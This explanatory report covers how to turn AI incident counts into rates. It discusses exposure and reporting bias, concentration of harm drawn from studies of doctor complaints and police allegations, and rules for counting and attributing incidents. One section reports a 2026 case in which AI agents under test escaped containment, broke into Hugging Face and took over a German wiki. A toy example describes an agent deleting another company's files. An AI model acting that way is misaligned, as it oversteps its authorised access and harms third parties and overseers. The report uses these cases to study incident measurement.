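# Computing and interpreting AI incident rates when a few deployments cause most of the harm

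## AI incident counts and what they leave out

An AI incident rate is the number of harmful events involving AI systems divided by some measure of how much people use those systems. Airlines and road-safety agencies have published similar rates for decades, but for AI, mostly only the incident counts are public. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, a yearly survey of the field, one widely used database recorded 362 incidents in 2025, up from 233 in 2024. That 55% rise could mean that AI systems became more dangerous, that more people used them, or that journalists wrote about their failures more often, and the count alone isn't enough to tell which. A rate is better, but it can also mislead if a handful of products or users cause most of the harm.

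### Developers, deployers and users

Suppose a pharmacy chain offers a chatbot in its app. The chain bought access to a language model trained by an AI company, wrote instructions for it and put its own name on the product. A customer asks the chatbot whether she can take ibuprofen with her blood-pressure tablets. It answers yes, and she ends up in hospital with damaged kidneys.

The AI company here is the *developer* (or lab), the organisation that trains a model. The pharmacy chain is the *deployer*, the organisation that puts the model into a product or service. The chatbot in the app is a *deployment*, one product or service that uses a model, and the customer is its *user*, the person or account that operates it. One company can be both developer and deployer, as OpenAI is with ChatGPT, and the AI Incident Database's *Chatbot developers* page lists such cases under both roles.

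An *incident* is an event in which someone alleges that the development, use or failure of an AI system caused or nearly caused harm. Her hospital stay is an incident, and the error would still have counted, as a near miss, if a pharmacist had caught it at the counter. *Misuse* is using an AI system to do harm or to break the provider's rules, whether or not harm follows. A customer who gets the same chatbot to help word a forged prescription has misused it even if the forgery fools nobody. If the forgery does fool somebody, the event is also an incident.

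McGregor (2026), who directs the organisation behind the AI Incident Database, recalled in the talk *The Next 6,173 AI Incident Reports* that the word "incident" was chosen deliberately over several alternatives. "Accidents" and "failures" leave out intentional harm, while "vulnerabilities" and "hazards" are not events.

Real cases are rarely as clear as the pharmacy example. In *What the Numbers Show About AI's Harms*, Booth (2026) reported for TIME that more than a third of the database's incidents since 2023 involve an unknown developer. Daniel Atherton, one of the database's editors, explained to Booth that when a scam video circulates on Facebook, the press names Meta, but nobody reports which tool made the video.

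### The two main public records

The AI Incident Database is an open collection of cases, launched in 2020. Anyone may submit a report, usually a news article. Human editors check that an AI system was involved enough to count, then merge reports about the same event into a single numbered entry. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, 2024) discusses the editors' working definition of an incident, which includes near harm as well as harm. One early entry concerns Uber's self-driving cars running red lights.

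On 13 October 2025 the database held 1,200 incidents backed by 5,300 reports, according to *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026). By May 2026 it had 6,173 reports. By 21 September its newest entry was Incident 1697, a serial number that only roughly indicates the total number of incidents.

The other main source needs far less human labour. The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs an automated news monitor, described in its *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*. A news platform called Event Registry processes more than 150,000 articles a day and groups them into events, of which about a thousand a day concern AI. A small language model filters out apparently irrelevant events, and a larger one sorts the rest into incidents, hazards and unrelated events. The same two-stage check then runs on the individual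 articles. If their labels differ from the event's label, the most common label is used. Finally, a model compares each new event with the ten most similar ones on file to determine whether they belong together. The pipeline collects articles for only four days after an event, and later coverage is likely to be recorded as a separate event, so a story that stays in the news can be counted more than once.

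The OECD defines an "incident" as an event that causes actual harm and a "hazard" as one that could plausibly lead to harm. On 12 November 2026, its *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* contained about 18,935 incidents and hazards combined, roughly eleven times the AI Incident Database's total. The gap comes from how the two projects collect entries and what they include, since both observe the same world. Recent hazards in the monitor include Microsoft's lobbying against a ban on Chinese data-centre components and a forecast that AI will cost Germany 800,000 jobs over fifteen years, neither of which had yet hurt anyone.

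Both series rise steeply. The AI Incident Database had fewer than 100 incidents a year until 2022, then 149 in 2023, 233 in 2024 and 362 in 2025. The OECD's monthly count of incidents, excluding hazards, peaked at 435 in January 2026, when its six-month average was 326. These figures are not final. Stanford HAI notes that the database's totals for past years keep changing as editors add older cases. The OECD changed its sorting method in November 2024 and has been relabelling its earlier entries to match.

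There is no complete figure for 2026 yet, but the number of new entries gives some idea. Atherton's quarterly *AI Incident Roundup* covers 101 new entry numbers for August to October in its November 2025 edition, 108 for November to January in its February 2026 edition, and 148 for May to July in its August 2026 edition. The entry numbers between the last two editions leave 109 for February to April. However, editors can add an entry years after the event. One entry they added in September 2026 concerns a Kansas police lieutenant whose arrest a local station had covered in October 2022.

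### What a count is made of

Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, point out that a raw count mixes three things: how much people use AI systems, how often use leads to harm, and how likely a harmful event is to come to light. Written as an equation:

recorded incidents = exposure × incident rate × reporting probability

*Exposure* is the amount of opportunity for harm, in whatever unit suits the case: conversations, tasks, users, miles. The *incident rate* is the number of incidents per unit of exposure. The *reporting probability* is the chance that an incident that happened is detected and enters the count. Exposure times rate gives the incidents that happened, and multiplying by the reporting probability leaves the ones that somebody recorded. The equation holds by definition, provided that all three terms refer to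 the same kind of event and that the recorded events really took place. (Both databases rely on allegations and press reports, so a few may not have.)

Suppose customers hold 10 million conversations with the pharmacy chatbot in a year and 2 in every 100,000 end in harm, which makes 200 incidents. If one in twenty reaches a public database, the database lists 10 for that year. Suppose it lists 20 for the next year.

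| | Conversations | Incidents per 100,000 | Incidents that happened | Reporting probability | Recorded |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Year 1 | 10 million | 2 | 200 | 5% | 10 |
| Year 2, more use | 20 million | 2 | 400 | 5% | 20 |
| Year 2, worse product | 10 million | 4 | 400 | 5% | 20 |
| Year 2, more reporting | 10 million | 2 | 200 | 10% | 20 |

If the count doubled because use doubled, twice as many people were harmed, though each conversation is as safe as before. If it doubled because the product got worse, somebody should find out what changed in the chatbot. If it doubled because people reported more incidents, harm to customers hasn't increased; a newspaper series on pharmacy apps, for example, may have prompted readers to write in. The count could even double while the product improves, if use grows enough. Forty million conversations at 1 incident per 100,000 would also produce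 400 incidents, with 20 in the record.

The same arithmetic applies to the real figures. The AI Incident Database's yearly count grew by a factor of 1.55 from 2024 to 2025. If use of AI doubled and reporting stayed the same, the incident rate fell by 22%, since 1.55 divided by 2 is 0.78. If the reporting probability also rose by a fifth, the rate fell by 35%. But if use grew by only 20% and reporting did not change, the rate rose by 29%. The figures for use and reporting are hypothetical, because no common unit of use exists for everything in the database. The database lists self-driving cars, facial recognition and chatbots together, and Simon Mylius of MIT FutureTech complained to Booth that this makes trends very hard to see.

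People who cite incident counts often don't adjust them for how much AI is used. *The Watchtower Imperative* (2026), a paper on evaluating advanced AI, treats the rising curve as a sign that deployment is outpacing safety assurance. That may be so, but the curve would look the same if each use of AI had become somewhat safer while use grew fast. The paper also calls the counts severe underestimates, which is very likely right, but undercounting distorts a trend only if the share of incidents recorded changes. If the databases catch 1% of incidents every year, the ratio of one year's count to another's is still accurate.

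The share of incidents that get recorded changes over time. Atherton attributes part of the rise in the database to closer media scrutiny of AI. His own searches also affect what is recorded. Before Kosovo's election of June 2026, he noticed reports of faked videos there and searched the local press, working backwards in time. At least 15 of the 148 entries for May to July concern Kosovo, a country of fewer than two million people. Atherton warns readers not to treat such clusters as a measure of how often harm occurred in a particular country or involved a particular company. News-based sources also have persistent biases. Mengesha and colleagues note that these sources favour sudden, dramatic events in English over harm that is slow or spread thinly across many people.

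The OECD partly corrects for growing media attention by measuring AI incidents as a share of all AI news. It reports that this share has fallen, even though the press seems to cover incidents more. This share is not an incident rate, because product launches and stock-market listings add to AI news without adding to the number of conversations with AI systems.

Companies can see far more incidents internally than public databases record. In *AI agent incident toll has risen to tens of thousands*, Marcus (2026) relayed a September 2026 Axios report of at least tens of thousands of incidents with AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own) at OpenAI and other firms. Most were not known to have caused real-world harm, so many would not meet the public databases' definitions of an incident. Even so, by that month the AI Incident Database had collected fewer than 1,700 entries since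 its founding, across all kinds of AI. Legal reporting duties do little to close the gap, because the European Union's AI Act and California's SB-53 cover only certain companies and serious events, and the authorities who receive the reports have no duty to publish them.

The incident count on the left of the equation can mix unequal units, because one database entry may cover a single case or many. Mengesha and colleagues searched the AI Incident Database for conversations in which a chatbot encouraged suicide or self-harm among US users, or failed to discourage it. They found 2 matching entries for 2024 and 12 for 2025. The 2024 entries represented two harmful conversations, while the 2025 entries represented between 10,014 and 110,025, because a few of them, including a statement by OpenAI about its users, summarised whole groups of cases.

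### When the average describes almost nobody

Even when all three factors are right, the result is an average, which can hide who causes the harm. Suppose the lab behind the pharmacy chatbot supplies its model to 100 deployers, each with one product and 100,000 conversations a year. Together the products cause 200 incidents in 10 million conversations, or 2 per 100,000. If 96 of the products cause one incident each and the other four cause 26 each, then 96 have half the average rate and four have 13 times the average rate.

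This concentration of harm changes what a regulator or a lab would do. Bringing the four products down to the level of the others would prevent 100 incidents a year, half the total. Making the other 96 products 10% safer would require work by 96 companies and prevent about ten. The lab's average rate can also change when every product is as safe as it was the year before. If traffic to the four dangerous products doubles, the total becomes 304 incidents in 10.4 million conversations, and the average rises by 46%.

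The question of whether a few sources account for much of the harm comes from medicine, where Marie Bismark and colleagues found in 2013 that 3% of Australia's doctors accounted for 49% of formal complaints from patients. An incident count alone cannot show whether AI incidents are similarly concentrated among a few deployments or users.

### The order of the analysis

The steps build on one another, so a mistake in an early one carries through to the rest.

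1. Define the incident. An analyst has to decide whether a near miss counts, and whether a thousand similar harms make one entry or a thousand.
2. Attribute it to a developer, a deployer, a user or some combination of them.
3. Choose a denominator. Conversations may suit a chatbot and miles a car, and the choice can reverse a ranking.
4. Allow for unequal reporting, since a famous company's failures reach the news more easily than an obscure one's.
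5. Measure concentration, and check how much of it chance alone would produce. With small counts, some actors will look bad through plain bad luck.
6. Compare labs, taking into account that some serve riskier uses than others.
7. Direct oversight at the few actors who cause most of the harm, if the earlier steps show that they exist and that someone can identify them in time.

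## Complaints against doctors and police: how a few account for many

Medical regulators know which doctor each complaint is about and roughly how many doctors are practising. For AI incidents, one or both of these facts are usually missing, so the incident databases can't yet be used to measure how concentrated the incidents are. Researchers who study doctors can measure what share of all complaints are about the 1% of doctors with the most complaints, and whether the same doctors keep attracting them, though it is harder to establish whether those doctors are also bad at their jobs.

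### Complaints to Australian regulators

In each Australian state and territory, patients can complain in writing to a health service commission, free of charge and without a lawyer. *Identification of doctors at risk of recurrent complaints* (Bismark, Spittal and colleagues, 2013) covers 18,907 formal complaints against 11,148 doctors, made to seven of the eight commissions, mostly from 2000 to 2011. About 61% concerned clinical care, such as treatment or diagnosis, and 23% concerned communication, such as a doctor's manner.

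These doctors had about two complaints each on average, but a few had far more. Among doctors with at least one complaint over a decade, 15% accounted for 49% of the total. Among all practising doctors, 3% accounted for the same 49%, and 1%, fewer than 500 people, accounted for a quarter. The figure falls from 15% to 3% because the larger group includes doctors with no complaints, so a top share means little unless the reader knows which group it refers to.

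*Prevalence and characteristics of complaint-prone doctors in private practice in Victoria* (Bismark, Spittal and Studdert, 2011), an earlier study, examined 3,122 complaints against 2,141 doctors over ten years. It found that 96 doctors, each with four or more complaints, accounted for 17.6% of complaints. The paper reports these doctors as 4.5% of those with a complaint, which is easy to misread as much less concentrated than the national figures of 3% and 49% because it leaves out doctors with no complaints. They were about 0.9% of the some 10,400 doctors in private practice in the state, which is closer to the national figures of 1% and 25%. The two results aren't independent, because the national study also drew on Victoria's complaints.

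A top share describes past complaints, and someone will always have the most. To find out whether the same doctors would keep attracting complaints, the 2013 study used *recurrent-event survival analysis*. In ordinary survival analysis, researchers follow patients until an event, often death, that happens to each of them at most once. The recurrent version allows the event to happen more than once.

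Observation of each doctor starts at the first complaint. The model estimates how likely the doctor is to receive another one in the next short stretch of time, given the doctor's specialty, age, sex, location and number of complaints so far. The complaint count rises with each new complaint, so the same doctor can have a count of one in March and two in June. The method also allows for records of different lengths: a doctor whose first complaint came in 2010 contributes only a year or two of observation, and the model doesn't treat the years after the study as free of complaints.

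The model's hazard ratios compare the risk at any given moment between otherwise similar doctors. A doctor with two complaints had 1.9 times the risk of another complaint as a doctor with one. The risk was 6 times as high for a doctor with five complaints, and about 30 times as high for a doctor with ten or more. A doctor with a third complaint had a 57% chance of another within two years, and a doctor with a fifth had a 79% chance. Individual doctors' chances ranged from under 10% to over 80%. One 62-year-old male general practitioner received ten complaints in about nine years. His estimated risk of another was 39% after the fourth, 61% after the fifth and 94% after the sixth.

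### Malpractice payments in the United States

Patients can easily complain to an Australian commission. Paid malpractice claims are a stricter measure, because each one required a payment. *Prevalence and Characteristics of Physicians Prone to Malpractice Claims* (Studdert, Bismark and colleagues, 2016) analysed 66,426 claims paid against 54,099 US physicians from 2005 to 2014. About 1% of all physicians accounted for 32% of the claims.

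This result is less extreme than it looks next to the Australian one, because the 1% are the physicians who had two or more paid claims in ten years. These roughly 8,700 physicians averaged 2.5 claims each. The other 84% of physicians with a claim had exactly one. Some concentration is unavoidable because paid claims are so rare. The United States has roughly 880,000 physicians, so even if every claim had involved a different one, less than 8% of the profession would have accounted for all the claims.

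A better test is whether physicians with claims in one period have more than their share of claims in the next. *Association of Past and Future Paid Medical Malpractice Claims* (Hyman, Lerner and colleagues, 2023) applied this test to every licensed physician in the country, using two five-year periods.

| Paid claims in 2009–2013 | Physicians | Had a paid claim in 2014–2018 | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
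| None | 841,961 | 27,925 | 3.3% |
| One | 34,512 | 4,276 | 12.4% |
| Two | 4,189 | 939 | 22.4% |
| Three or more | 1,214 | 449 | 37.0% |

Chance alone can't explain this concentration. When Hyman and colleagues randomly assigned claims to physicians in a simulation, using each state's average rate, about 16 physicians had three or more claims in the later period, compared with 883 in the real data.

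They also checked whether a known claim attracts more claims, for example because lawyers look for doctors who have paid before. Past claims predicted future ones about equally well in the nineteen states that publish physicians' paid claims and in the states that keep them private, so publicity doesn't seem to explain the pattern.

The table shows that trying to prevent claims by monitoring only physicians with earlier claims would miss most of those who have one later. Of the 33,589 physicians with a claim in the later period, 83% had none in the earlier one. Physicians with three or more earlier claims were eleven times as likely as those with none to have a claim in the later period, but there were only 1,214 of them.

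### Allegations against police in Chicago

In policing, complaints can be compared with a separate outcome. Kyle Rozema and Max Schanzenbach combined the personnel records of Chicago police officers from 2002 to 2014 with more than 50,000 civilian allegations of misconduct. They looked at whether allegations against an officer predicted later payouts in civil rights lawsuits. According to the American Economic Association's summary, they controlled for factors such as service in high-crime areas.

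The 1% of Chicago officers with the most allegations generated almost five times the average number of payouts, which is still only about 5% of all payouts. Below roughly the 80th to 90th percentile, officers with allegations differed little from officers with none, as the American Economic Association also reports. Allegations could be used to identify the worst officers, but a ranking of everybody else would have been close to meaningless.

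The allegations themselves were less concentrated than complaints against Australian doctors. The Invisible Institute, a Chicago journalism organisation, calculated that 11% of officers with at least one accusation had 36% of all accusations, while more than half had three or fewer. Terrill and Ingram's *Citizen Complaints Against the Police* (2016) also found that a small percentage of officers in eight US cities received a disproportionate share of complaints. The Society Pages, a sociology website, reports that across a range of studies, 4% to 12% of officers received 20% to 41% of complaints. These figures come from different cities and probably cover different lengths of time, so they don't show that complaints are more concentrated in one police force than in another.

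Counting complaints officer by officer also misses the links between officers. In *The Network Structure of Police Misconduct*, Wood and colleagues connected Chicago officers named in the same complaint. Their network contained 9,225 officers and 16,503 complaints over six years. Most officers had only a few ties, while a smaller number were deeply embedded in the network. An officer may have many complaints partly because of the colleagues he works with, so moving him to another unit could change his record.

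### Scoring the risk of another complaint

Few regulators have the staff to run a survival analysis, so *The PRONE score* (Spittal, Bismark and Studdert, 2015) turns the Australian data into a points score that a clerk can calculate by hand. PRONE stands for Predicted Risk Of New Event. A doctor receives up to 21 points, based on specialty, sex, number of complaints and time since the last complaint.

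A male plastic surgeon with five complaints, the latest less than six months old, scores 15 points. He gets 6 for his specialty, 5 for the number of complaints, 2 for how recent the latest one is and 2 for being male. A female anaesthetist whose only complaint is more than a year old scores 0. Another complaint followed within two years in 88% of cases that scored 15 to 17 and in 14% of cases that scored 0 to 2.

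The usual measure of accuracy for such a score is the c-statistic, which is the probability that a randomly chosen case in which another complaint followed has a higher score than a randomly chosen case in which none did. Random guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. PRONE had a c-statistic of 0.70, which its developers call moderate. The number of previous complaints alone gave 0.66, so specialty, sex and timing added only a little.

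How a regulator can use the score depends on the threshold it sets. At 12 points or more, PRONE flagged 723 cases, and another complaint followed in 594 of them (82%). But this threshold missed 87% of the 4,401 cases that led to another complaint. A threshold of 3 points caught 94% of those cases, but it also flagged about four in five of the cases with no further complaint. Spittal and colleagues suggest using the low threshold for something harmless, such as a letter of advice, and the high one for a referral to the medical board.

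In a larger follow-up, *Identification of practitioners at high risk of complaints to health profession regulators*, Spittal, Bismark and Studdert (2019) extended the score to 715,415 practitioners in 14 health professions. Of the doctors above the new score's high-risk threshold, 93% received another complaint within two years, compared with 6% of nurses and 5% of midwives, mainly because complaints against nurses and midwives are rare. When hardly anyone in a profession receives a complaint, most of the people a score flags will never get one. General practitioners drew 75 complaints per 1,000 practitioner-years, while registered nurses drew about 6.

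Morris and Spittal (2023) later adapted the approach for Ontario in *Grading pharmacists' risk of complaints to a regulator*, using 3,675 complaints and the records of 17,308 pharmacists. A previous complaint was again one of the predictors. *Risk identification and prediction of complaints and misconduct against health practitioners* (2023) reviewed the field and listed only three practical tools, two of which were versions of PRONE. AusDoc's *Doctor complaint risk calculator 'not for pre-emptive AHPRA strikes'* reports that Spittal doesn't want the Australian regulator to open investigations based on a score. He thinks the score is better suited to sorting complaints the regulator has already received.

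### Do many complaints mean bad practice?

Complaints cluster and recur, but the clustering could have innocent causes. The most obvious is that some doctors see more patients. Suppose two surgeons each attract one complaint per 2,000 patients. If one treats 1,000 patients a year and the other 4,000, after ten years the first will have 5 complaints and the second 20, even though they operate equally well.

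Workload alone can't explain the Australian figures. If 3% of doctors have 49% of complaints, they average about 31 times as many each as the other 97%, and nobody works 31 times as many hours as a typical colleague. But the effect of workload multiplies with that of other factors, such as specialty. In the 2019 data, surgeons drew 112 complaints per 1,000 practitioner-years and anaesthetists 24, a ratio of 4.6. A surgeon who also sees three times as many patients as other surgeons would be expected to draw 14 times as many complaints as a typical anaesthetist, from specialty and patient numbers alone. Luck could explain part of the remaining gap, since the 3% were picked out for having the most complaints.

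The studies differ in how much of this they removed. The Victorian study of 2011 counted doctors and had no measure of how many patients each one saw. The national study of 2013 had the same weakness, but its estimate of a sixfold risk of another complaint after five complaints was adjusted for specialty, age, sex and location. Hyman and colleagues had data on specialty only for Illinois. In high-risk specialties there, such as surgery, a physician with one earlier claim had about 3 times the risk of a physician with none. In other specialties, the risk was about 4 times as high. So although specialty explains why surgeons have more claims than psychiatrists, it doesn't explain why some surgeons keep having more claims than others.

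Workload is harder to rule out. Hyman and colleagues had no data on patient numbers, and they argue that each physician serves as his or her own control because workloads stay fairly stable. This argument is weak because a physician who is always busy would have more claims in both periods, so past claims would predict future ones without any difference in care. The 2019 Australian study adjusted for clinical hours, and one earlier complaint still multiplied the risk by 2.6, while seven or more multiplied it by 12. However, the hours were averages for people of the same profession, specialty, sex and age, so a doctor who works twice as much as similar colleagues still looks riskier than he or she is. In the United States, Gerald Hickson and colleagues adjusted for each doctor's clinical activity in 2002 and still found that patient complaints were associated with lawsuits, according to Patient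 Safety Solutions' *Relation of Complaints about Physicians to Outcomes* (2017).

Some doctors also take on sicker patients. A critic quoted in the news site STAT's coverage of the US malpractice study (Boodman, 2016) offered this as an explanation for the repeated claims. David Studdert, the study's lead author, conceded the point but thought it couldn't account for the whole pattern, and called substandard care "the obvious candidate". None of the large studies of complaints and claims measured how ill each doctor's patients were, so his view of what explains the rest of the pattern is a judgement.

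The complaint data generally don't show whether a complaint was justified, because the Australian commissions mostly try to settle disputes rather than rule on who was right. Bismark and colleagues reran their analysis on 10,010 complaints about more serious matters, such as poor clinical care or sexual contact, and got very similar results. This makes trivial grievances a less likely explanation for the pattern, but a serious allegation can still be wrong. The risk of a further complaint was also more than twice as high for doctors in one state or territory as for comparable doctors in another, perhaps partly because the two places handle complaints differently.

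Complaints can also cluster because a few people file many of them. *Complaints against health professionals regarding patients' suicidal thoughts and behaviours*, a study of Dutch disciplinary cases, found that 11% of complainants had filed 29% of the complaints. Tribunals upheld 10% of the complaints from these repeat complainants, compared with 24% overall. But dismissing complaints that look weak can lose useful information. Chicago dismissed half of all civilian allegations because the accuser hadn't sworn an affidavit, and according to Northwestern's Institute for Policy Research, those allegations predicted misconduct as strongly as the sworn ones.

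The most direct test is whether the patients of doctors with many complaints fare worse. *Use of Unsolicited Patient Observations to Identify Surgeons with Increased Risk for Postoperative Complications* (Cooper, Guillamondegui and colleagues, 2017) compared complications among 32,125 patients at seven US academic medical centres with the number of complaints about each surgeon in the 24 months before the operation. ECRI (2017), a patient-safety organisation, notes that the analysis accounted for differences between patients, surgeons and operations. About 11% of patients had a complication. The complication rate was 13.9% higher for the quarter of surgeons with the most complaints than for the quarter with the fewest, according to the trade publication OR Manager (2017).

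That difference is relative, so if 10 in 100 patients of the least complained-about surgeons had a complication, about 11.4 in 100 patients of the most complained-about surgeons would. Complaints are therefore some guide to clinical harm, but the gap in harm is far smaller than the gap in complaints. The comparison with the Australian ratio of 31 is rough, because that ratio concerns the top 3% of doctors and this one concerns a quarter of surgeons. Even so, the finding that 3% of doctors draw half the complaints does not show that they cause half the harm.

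Cooper and colleagues (2019) did the same analysis with coworkers' reports of unprofessional behaviour by surgeons. Credentialing Resource Center's *Patients more likely to experience complications* gives the figures, from about 13,700 patients and 200 surgeons. Complications were 14.3% more common for surgeons with one to three reports than for surgeons with none, and 11.9% more common for those with four or more. The complication rate didn't keep rising with the number of reports, which it should have done if the reports measured how dangerous a surgeon was.

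It's also unclear whose fault the extra complications are. Patient Safety Solutions describes an editorial on the 2017 study which suggested that surgeons with poor interpersonal skills may end up with weaker teams, whose work then harms patients even if the surgeon's own work is adequate. It also describes an editorial that pointed to causes such as understaffing, which can leave one doctor with many complaints. A high count is a good reason for a regulator to look more closely at a doctor and the clinic around him, but it doesn't establish the cause.

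### What carries over to AI

Among the parties to an AI incident, a deployer is most like a doctor, because it is an identifiable organisation, it often runs the same product for years, and somebody could keep a record of its incidents. A regulator with such a record could treat the pharmacy chain as "a deployer with two incidents" and estimate its risk of a third, much as the Australian researchers did for doctors. But deployers differ in size far more than doctors do. A doctor can only see so many patients in a working week, whereas one chatbot may hold a few hundred conversations a year and another hundreds of millions. Leaving out workload weakened the medical studies, but it would make a comparison of deployers invalid.

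A model is much less like a doctor, because many products can run copies of it at once. Suppose a faulty model is in 50 products and causes two incidents in each. A regulator who ranks the products by incident count finds no concentration, even though one fault caused all 100 incidents. A lab may also replace a model before a year's worth of incidents has built up, whereas a doctor's record covers a whole career. It isn't obvious how much of the old model's record should count against the new one.

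User accounts have the opposite problem, since one person can open several. In a group of 89 people who cause 100 incidents, 88 might cause one each and one man the other 12. He is about 1% of the group and causes 12% of the incidents. If the company closes his account after every third incident and he returns under a new name each time, the data show four accounts with three incidents each. The worst 1% of accounts then has about 3% of the incidents, although nobody's behaviour has changed. A doctor can't escape a complaint record this way, because the licence is tied to a verified identity.

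Rarity may be an even bigger obstacle, as it was with nurses and midwives. The 2019 score flagged only 17.6% of the doctors who went on to receive a complaint, but it wrongly flagged just 0.2% of the rest. Of the doctors it flagged, 93% did receive a complaint, because complaints against doctors are common. Even below the threshold, about one doctor in ten received one within two years. If an AI company had a million users, one in 1,000 of whom would misuse the product, a score exactly as accurate as the one for doctors would flag 176 users correctly and 1,998 wrongly. That means 92% of the flagged users would be innocent. A company can probably do better, since it can often examine the conversations, while the Australian researchers had only basic personal details and a history of complaints.

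## Deciding what counts as one incident and who is answerable for it

AI incidents mostly come to light through news stories, whereas a medical regulator receives each complaint as a separate file with a doctor's name on it. One news story may describe a single death, a lawsuit over an earlier death, or a fault that affected thousands of people. Before anyone can calculate a rate, somebody has to decide how many incidents each story contains and which companies or people to name for each one.

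### Writing a question that a count can answer

"Are chatbots driving people to suicide?" has no numerical answer, because it leaves open which chatbots, which conversations and what a chatbot has to do. Mengesha and colleagues propose a form called SORT for making such questions countable. It has four parts:

- **Subject:** who or what is at risk.
- **Opportunity:** what exposes the subject to the harm.
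- **Risk event:** the harm to count.
- **Timeframe:** the period the count covers.

The subject (S), opportunity (O), risk event (R) and timeframe (T) fit into one question: "Among [S] that [O], how many [R] per [T]?" In the original example, the subject is conversations between US users and chatbots, and the opportunity is that the user seeks support for suicidal thoughts or self-harm. The risk event is a chatbot encouraging those thoughts or failing to discourage them, and the timeframe is a calendar year.

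This version counts conversations. An analyst could instead make people the subject and suicide the risk event. Someone who had a hundred harmful conversations before taking his own life would then add one to the count instead of a hundred. Both counts are sensible, but they can't be compared with each other. The choice also determines the denominator, because the subject and the opportunity together define the exposure.

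A very narrow question can leave too little data. If the question is about teenagers who died by suicide, few entries will match fully, and many will match only partly because the person was an adult or survived. Mengesha and colleagues treat a large number of partial matches as a sign that the question is too narrow.

Analysts also need a rule for which date to use, since a harm that began in November 2024 may first appear in the news in March 2025. *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) analysed 9,001 incidents from public databases. For incidents with both dates known, the database date was a median of 117 days after the harm began. The choice of date can therefore change an annual count noticeably.

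### How much one entry can contain

*Indexing AI Risks with Incidents, Issues, and Variants* (McGregor, Paeth and Lam, 2022) introduced two categories that the AI Incident Database records besides incidents: issues and variants. An *issue* is an alleged harm that hasn't happened yet or that nobody has detected. For example, research showing that small changes to a street sign can fool an AI system is an issue until somebody alters a sign this way on a real road. A *variant* is an incident with the same causes, similar harms and the same AI system as one already in the database.

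The database groups variants under the first reported incident. If the pharmacy chatbot gave 50 customers the same wrong advice about ibuprofen, the database could hold one entry with 49 variants, so counting entries would give 1.

Entries also differ in size for other reasons. In the batch for May to July 2026, Atherton lists two Florida scams as separate entries. In both, fraudsters used AI-generated pictures of missing dogs to ask the owners for vet fees. The batch has a single entry for Discord's automated moderation system, which reportedly banned more than 8,000 users by mistake. Counting entries therefore gives the two dog scams twice the weight of all the Discord bans.

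Some events have no obvious unit for counting incidents. Paeth and colleagues discuss the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which a discriminatory algorithm contributed to false fraud accusations against thousands of families. An editor could record one incident or one for each family. It's also unclear when the faulty parts of the algorithm came into use, and the harm had no clear end because the authorities took many of the children into foster care.

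Mengesha and colleagues' search of the AI Incident Database for self-harm cases shows how much the counting rule matters. The search matched two entries for 2024, both about individual suicides. It matched 12 for 2025, of which six concerned individual people, three reported safety tests in which testers obtained harmful replies, and three were *composite entries*, which describe a general pattern instead of a single event. Two of the composite entries, one based on OpenAI's statement about its users and one on a review of harmful chatbot personas, account for almost all of the estimated harms in the 2025 entries.

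The OECD monitor had 8 matching entries for 2024 and 77 for 2025. After the researchers removed composites and duplicates, 1 individual case was left for 2024 and 3 for 2025.

| Unit of counting | 2024 | 2025 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Incident Database, all matching entries | 2 | 12 | 6 times |
| AI Incident Database, entries about individual people | 2 | 6 | 3 times |
| AI Incident Database, estimated harms within entries | 2 | 10,014–110,025 | 5,000 to 55,000 times |
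| OECD monitor, all matching entries | 8 | 77 | 10 times |
| OECD monitor, individual cases without duplicates | 1 | 3 | 3 times |

The growth figures an analyst could calculate range from threefold to 55,000-fold. All are arithmetically correct, but none is a good estimate of the trend. The threefold figure starts from one or two cases, and the researchers' software is set to give no conclusion when either year has fewer than three full matches. The 55,000-fold figure comes mainly from two broad summaries that entered the database in 2025 and had no counterpart in 2024. Mengesha and colleagues separately estimated growth of about 1.7-fold from usage data.

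The number of entries can also stay flat while the number of harms rises. For wrongful arrests after a facial-recognition error, the same method found six entries in both 2022 and 2024. The 2022 entries contained six harms, while the 2024 entries contained between 15 and 71.

The safest practice is to record a low and a high estimate of the harms in each entry, mark composite entries, and publish the results with and without them. A composite can help show the scale of a problem, but it is of little use for comparing companies unless it splits the harms by company.

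### One break-in, several possible counts

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The AI Incident Database records the break-in as a single entry, *Incident 1604* (2026), with 12 reports. One of those reports, a technical reconstruction, counts 700 agents. The editors' notes mention nearly a million shortened web links that the agents created for the attack. According to another report, the attack also compromised a customer of a second company, Modal Labs.

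The break-in could count as one incident, as one per victim, or as 700, one per agent. One is the most sensible count for comparing companies. The 700 agents belonged to the same company and took part in the same operation, so they aren't 700 independent pieces of evidence about how often OpenAI's agents attack somebody. The break-in (Incident 1604) is also just one of 148 entries in the May to July batch. Counting each agent separately would raise the total to 847 incidents, and this one event would make up 83% of them.

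The OECD monitor has the opposite problem, with at least six entries for the same break-in. The earliest, the OECD's *OpenAI AI Models Escape Containment and Hack Hugging Face* (2026), dates from 21 July. Others followed on 25 July, 26 July, 28 July and 6 August. The monitor's four-day limit on collecting articles may explain some of the repeats, but not the separate entries for 25 and 26 July. The step that compares new events with similar ones on file presumably failed to match them.

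The sixth entry, the OECD's *OpenAI AI Agents Orchestrate Unauthorized Takeover of German Wiki* (2026), dates from 6 September and covers both the break-in and the takeover of a German programming site. Deleting it as a duplicate would lose the takeover, and keeping it whole would count the break-in again, so an analyst has to read the entry and split it.

The case also shows that attribution can change after an incident enters the record. Hugging Face first said that unknown AI agents had attacked it, and on 21 July OpenAI confirmed that the agents were its own (Fortune, 2026). A table of incidents by developer compiled a few days earlier would have listed the attack under "unknown". Such a table needs a cut-off date, and its compiler should recheck the unknown cases before each new edition.

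### Three tables from the same events

Once the incidents are separate, an analyst can sort them by model, by deployer or by user. Suppose there are six, involving model A from one lab and model B from another:

1. The pharmacy chatbot, which runs on model A, gives a customer wrong advice about ibuprofen.
2. It gives a second customer the same wrong advice.
3. A forger gets the pharmacy chatbot to word a fake prescription.
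4. He gets a letter-writing app, which also runs on model A, to word another.
5. He gets a homework app, which runs on model B, to word a third.
6. An agent running on model B deletes another company's files while the lab is testing it.

| Model | Incidents | Count |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 4 |
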